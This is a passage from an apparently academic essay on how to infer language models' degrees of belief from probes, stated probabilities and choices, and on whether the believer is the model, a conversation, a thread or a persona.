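Suppose a probe has passed all these tests. It works on new topics and hidden beliefs, and the model uses the state it reads. If the doctor asks about another patient and the probe outputs 0.7, it still does not follow that the model is 70% confident that this patient has kidney disease.

The number depends on how the researcher trained the probe. Imagine that 100 of her training sentences produced almost the same activations as the sentence about this patient, and that 70 of them were true. The probe has to give all 100 about the same output $q$. The usual training loss for them is, on average,

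$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = 0.7$. The output is 0.7 because 70% of similar training sentences were true. If the researcher had left out half of the false ones, 70 out of 85 would have been true, and the output would have been about 0.82. The model and its activations would have been exactly the same.

The model's own confidence in those 100 sentences might be 0.95, if it is overconfident, or 0.55. The probe would give 0.7 either way, and calibrating the probe would only hide the model's error.

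The distinction between belief and its correlates matters whenever researchers describe a change in a probe's output as a change in credence. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether implanting one belief changes related ones. For example, training a model on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 might shift its "credence" that astronomy textbooks will be updated in 2026. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs that should not have changed also moved. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were steadier, but related ones did not always change much. These findings are informative about the direction of change, but if an output rose from 0.4 to 0.6, we could not conclude that the model had become 20 percentage points more confident.

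One way to fix the scale is to compare the probe's output with the model's choices. Suppose that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, and that the model orders the test whenever the probe's output exceeds 0.7. If the model weighs the harms as instructed, an output of 0.7 corresponds to a credence of 20%. Repeating this with other ratios of harm would produce a table for converting outputs into credences. But the table would be wrong if the model gave missed cases more or less weight than the prompt did. Inferring credences from choices alone, without a probe, faces the same difficulty.

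Yamin and colleagues' tests of reports against decisions would not supply the missing scale either. The tests are designed for probabilities obtained by any method, so a researcher could apply them to a probe. But when there is only one condition to diagnose, they check only whether the outputs sort the patients into the right groups and whether decisions shift in the right direction as the outputs rise. If she squared the odds behind every output, turning 0.7 into 0.84, the groups and their order would stay the same, so the test result would too.

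However, the scale need not come from choice. A researcher could use a lottery as a yardstick, as comparativists do, but compare the probe's outputs instead of the model's bets. If a fair lottery has 100 tickets, and the probe gives 0.7 both for "one of these 85 tickets will win" and for the patient's disease, then the model's credence in the disease is 0.85. Any distortion in the probe affects both outputs equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. This assumes that the probe works the same way for lotteries and diagnoses, and that it reads the model's confidence that one of the tickets will win, not just the 85% figure that the prompt implies.

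A researcher could also check the probe by looking at how the model responds to evidence. If a blood marker is eight times as likely in people with a disease as in people without it, finding the marker should multiply the odds of disease by 8, so a model with a credence of 0.3 should move to 0.77. If the probe squared the model's odds, its reading would go from 0.16 to 0.92. That multiplies the odds by 64, and the researcher could correct for this. But she would see the same change if the probe were accurate and the model overreacted to the evidence.

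Each method therefore gets its scale by assuming that the model weighs harms, judges lotteries or learns from evidence rationally. For a behaviourist, only the method based on harms connects the output to a credence, because only it involves choice. A mentalist who defines credence by its whole causal role can use all three. If all three gave the same conversion from outputs to credences, the researcher would have a good reason to trust it, since the model's errors about harms, lotteries and evidence would have to match to produce the same wrong answer.

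## Whether there is a believer, and which entity it is

An observer who infers a credence of 20% from a model's choices or activations assumes that something has that credence. Keeling and Street question this assumption. They argue that when researchers ascribe credences to language models, they mean literally that the models have the same kind of mental state that people have. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have such states, and say that the usual measures may not track them even if they exist.

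Researchers ascribe confidence to models about who directed a film or whether a patient is ill, as well as about which word comes next. So "the model is 70% confident" cannot always be shorthand for a next-token probability.

Keeling and Street use inference to the best explanation to argue that credences may exist. A model can move around a simulated building by typing "left" and "right", and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in text. Probes show that activations contain information about which sentences are true. This information could be part of a desire rather than a belief, if the model tended to want what is true, and it might not come in degrees. The first possibility has some support, because the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma also separated true statements from false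 ones. The possibility that the information doesn't come in degrees has become less worrying since 2024, as researchers have decoded graded credences about hidden processes from several language models, though not yet about patients.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to chatbots is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think they have beliefs. The habit gives less support for ascribing numerical credences to them, because few users ever do that.

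### Objections to the usual measures

Keeling and Street object to the measures as evidence, so their objections apply even if models have credences. They object to reported confidence because the program draws the number at random. Suppose a model's credence that the 70-year-old man has kidney disease is 30%, and it has a 40% chance of writing "30%", a 35% chance of writing "20%" and a 25% chance of writing "40%". It will then misreport its credence in 60% of conversations.

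If the observer asks many times, the spread of answers will depend on settings that the user chooses. Suppose the network computes a logit of 0 for "Yes" and 2 for "No". From these same logits, the softmax formula gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 at a temperature of 1 and 0.27 at a temperature of 2. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, a doctor who treated the frequency of "Yes" as a credence would test the man only at the higher temperature.

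The sampling method can change the frequencies too. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability passes a chosen value $p$. In this example, with $p$ at 0.8 and a temperature of 1, it keeps only "No", so the model answers "No" every time and looks certain.

As a partial remedy, Keeling and Street suggest setting the temperature to the value used in training, typically 1, and setting $p$ to 1 so that no token is excluded. The frequencies then reflect the probabilities that the network learned. This removes a distortion, but Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make the undistorted frequencies match the model's confidence. People's answer frequencies don't match their confidence, since someone who is 70% confident that a film won an award will say "yes" each time you ask, not seven times out of ten.

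Next-token probabilities don't depend on which token is randomly sampled, but they apply to words rather than propositions. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting them into probabilities for propositions. The most refined rule has the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent.

That rule leaves out words like "probably" and "unlikely", which express an opinion without affirming or denying. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1, "No" 0.1 and "Unlikely" 0.8. The rule yields a credence of 0.5, although the model will most likely say that the disease is unlikely. Counting "Unlikely" as a denial yields 0.1, but treats it the same as a flat "No". Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence it expresses. They add that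 rewording a question can change the probabilities, so any such rule has to favour one wording arbitrarily.

### What experiments on choice change

Keeling and Street did not assess choice as a measure of belief when they raised their objections, because the researchers they discussed were not using it as evidence. Several groups have since measured how models choose when the stakes vary.

Some of those objections have less force when credences are inferred from choices. A model's choices are sampled text, so their frequencies change with the temperature, but the point at which the model switches from one option to the other need not. Suppose the logit for "Order the test" is 1 lower than the logit for "Decline" when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, and 1 higher when it is nine times as bad. At a temperature of 1, the model orders the test 27% of the time when the ratio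 is four and 73% when it is nine. At a temperature of 2, it does so 38% and 62% of the time. At both temperatures the frequency passes one half between the two ratios, so the observer infers a credence between 10% and 20% that the condition is present. Top-p sampling doesn't move the switch point either, because it never removes the more probable of two options. The switch point is less protected when the model reasons in writing first, because the temperature then affects the reasoning too.

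An observer also has a rule for inferring the model's credence in a proposition from the words it uses to state a choice. If the model minimises expected harm, it orders the test when its credence exceeds a threshold set by the stated harms. The observer has to assume that the model weighs the harms as instructed, but this assumption is definite and has testable consequences. Nobody has a comparable account of why the probability the model assigns to "Yes" should equal its credence.

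The experiments also strengthen the inference to the best explanation. Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case predicted capable models' advice, bets and votes. A credence explains these results better than it explains navigation of a simulated building, because it implies particular odds at which the model should change its decision. A rival explanation based on text patterns would have to predict the same odds. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

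### Which models are subject to the norms

Hofweber and colleagues (revised November 2025) think that whether a model has credences depends on how its developers trained it. They first consider a simple argument that models have beliefs because they know many things, and knowing something means believing it. They reject this argument because something can carry information without knowing anything. For example, we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about it.

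Their own argument depends on what makes a belief defective. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagining the same thing would not be defective for that reason. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for belief, and a state that isn't subject to this standard is not a belief, whatever it represents.

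Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to help it predict the next token. It may build an accurate model of the world along the way, but a false, simpler one that predicted the text better would be working as it should. Further training in which human raters reward truthful answers can make truth a standard for the model's states, which can then become beliefs. They think that curating the training text or changing the kind of model might have the same effect.

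Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A text predictor that gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6 is also arational, whereas a chatbot trained to be truthful may have made a mistake if it does the same. This is a claim about what credence is. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to assign credences to suitable models based on their next-token probabilities, which makes their position more optimistic than Keeling and Street's.

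One difficulty comes from Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution. If a text predictor's states should be judged only by how well they serve prediction, it is unclear why human beliefs shouldn't be judged only by how well they serve reproduction. A second difficulty is that the standard depends on a model's history. Suppose two networks had identical parameters, one from predicting text and the other after additional training for truthfulness. They would make the same choices and have the same activations, yet by this standard only one would have credences. Neither a betting test nor a probe could distinguish them, so anyone who expects those methods to settle whether a model has credences has to reject this part of the view.

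### The doctor's two conversations

The doctor got the 30% estimate and the advice against the test in separate conversations. If each conversation has its own believer, the model may not have contradicted itself, just as two people can disagree about a patient without either being incoherent.

Many coherence tests have this feature, including those of Yamin and colleagues and of Andrews and Sarkar. Andrews and Sarkar found that the incoherence in share forecasts almost disappeared within a single session, as one would expect if a single conversation were the believer. But their separate sessions used the same parameters and data, and repeating a question rarely changed the answer. The differences came mainly from which question was asked, and a settled opinion about a share should not depend on that.

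To know which answers to compare, then, an observer has to know what the believer is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, addresses a version of this question. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, so that he can discuss what has them without first settling whether they are real beliefs. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain, he wants an entity that does the actual processing, lasts through a conversation, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really has the ones it appears to have, and forms a unified system. There are four main candidates:

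- The model, meaning the network's structure and parameters. Chalmers objects that this is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves wildly differently in different contexts.
- A physical instance, meaning a particular machine running the model. A company may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.
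- A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is a real and lasting thing although no single machine holds it.
- A thread, meaning a sequence of virtual instances that take over the same conversation from one another.

Chalmers favours the thread, because companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation. Suppose one model gives the doctor a risk of 30%, and another then takes over with that answer in its transcript, but acts as if the risk were 15%. On Chalmers's view, a single interlocutor has changed its mind without new evidence, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would say that a second mind has replaced the first.

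Their reason is that the network, as it processes each token, stores vectors that it uses when it processes later ones. In one experiment, Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", and a representation of that word was active before the line began. The stored vectors carried that representation forward and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". A different model continuing from the transcript cannot use these vectors, so it has to compute its own and may choose another ending. But if the same model moves to a new server, it recomputes nearly identical vectors. This also answers the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next.

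The parameters have no activations until someone gives the model a prompt, and a probe reads the activations that arise in a particular conversation. For a mentalist, this is a good reason to ascribe the 30% degree of belief about the man's kidneys to the conversation. The parameters still matter, because they store what every conversation starts with. It makes little difference whether we ascribe the belief that Paris is in France to the model or to each conversation, but it makes more difference for the man's kidneys, where the model has to work out an answer.

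### Branching from the same reasoning

To measure how much it matters, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each of their three domains and asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely the unknown was, without asking for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case, then restarted the model five times from the end of each passage and asked for a probability. This gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

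They wanted to know what share of the variation within a case came from the reasoning passage:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between passages}}{\text{variance between passages} + \text{variance within passages}}$$

ICC stands for intraclass correlation coefficient. Suppose half the passages about the man produce an average answer of 20% and the other half 40%, so the averages lie 10 points either side of 30%. If individual answers also lie 10 points either side of their own passage's average, both variances are 100 and the ICC is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder's ICCs were typically around 0.5.

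About half of the variation within a case therefore depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write. This is a proportion, so it doesn't show how far apart the answers were, and the differences could have been too small to matter. The rest of the variation arose after the shared passage, so the model sometimes gave different numbers even with the same conversation history.

In a second experiment, they sampled 20 passages per case and gave the model all 16 of their prompts after each one. They used the reports to predict the decisions, and vice versa. Evidence from a different passage about the same case helped, which suggests that conversations with the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but evidence from the same passage usually predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin. This gives interpretationists, who ascribe beliefs wherever doing so best predicts behaviour,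 some reason to distinguish one conversation's beliefs from another's.

Branching also helps the behaviourist, who says that a credence consists partly in choices the agent would have made. With a model, unlike a person, a researcher can return to the moment before a question and ask something else, by replaying the transcript and changing only the last prompt.

### A credence that no conversation has

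Pooling choices from different conversations can produce a credence that appears in none of them. Suppose that a model reasons to a credence of 10% that the man has kidney disease in half of its conversations, and to one of 50% in the other half. It weighs the harms as instructed and never makes a mistake.

| How many times as bad a missed case is | Threshold | Conversations at 10% | Conversations at 50% | Tests ordered overall |
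|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | order | order | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | decline | order | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | decline | order | 50% |
| 2/3 | 60% | decline | decline | 0% |

No conversation has a credence of 30%, and none is hesitant, since each would produce the same choice every time it was replayed. But an observer who sees only the last column will probably describe one hesitant agent with a credence of about 30%, which is the average of the two credences.

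The average can also make the model appear to update poorly on evidence. Suppose a blood marker is eight times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, and the test finds the marker. By Bayes' rule, the credence should rise to 47% in the conversations where it started at 10% and to 89% in those where it started at 50%, for an average of 68%. A single agent that started at 30% should move to 77%. An observer who took the average for one agent's credence would conclude that the agent had underreacted, although the credence in every conversation had changed exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

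The average describes a population of conversations, so calling it the model's credence requires an argument that the population is a single believer. The average may be useful even without that argument, since a hospital predicting how many tests a model will order needs the figures for all conversations, and a forecaster may get better estimates by averaging many answers.

### Characters

A single conversation may also contain more than one believer, or none that lasts. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use words like "knows" and "thinks" without ascribing human characteristics to the language model itself. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) goes further and rejects the view that such characters are only projections in the user's mind and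 so have no beliefs.

Beckmann and Butlin draw a similar idea from experiments on personas, by which they mean stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to. The clearest case is the helpful assistant. Another persona, which claims to be conscious, sometimes emerges in long conversations about the model's own experience. Beckmann and Butlin edited the vectors that Qwen 3 32B had stored during such a conversation, shifting them towards the assistant persona without changing the text. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unedited version called itself a ghost in the machine all ten times, while the edited version always called itself a language model. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored internal states and not just through the transcript.

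This leads them to two further candidates. On the first, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a new persona is a new mind. The difficulty is that the new persona can draw on everything the old one worked out, such as the assistant's estimate that the man's risk is 30%. On the second, a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona's behaviour wherever the model adopts it, so one assistant takes part in millions of conversations. It could then have a credence of 77% that the man has the disease in a conversation where the doctor reports a positive marker, and 10% in another where she reports a negative one. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, and that different experiences would explain the different beliefs, as they do when a person changes her mind over time. Even on this view, an observer should not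 average the two figures.

Characters also complicate comparisons between choices and probes. Suppose the doctor asks a model to answer as Charles Darwin, who died long before anyone knew that genes are made of DNA. If the model plays the part well, it will decline bets on that claim, so an observer who infers credence from the bets will measure Darwin's. A probe may measure something else. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues in which convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact. But training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more deeply, and Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for truth that depended on the persona. A low credence from the bets and a high one from the probe could both be correct, the first for the character and the second for the model or its usual persona. A researcher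 could check for this by repeating the bets after telling the model to stop playing Darwin.
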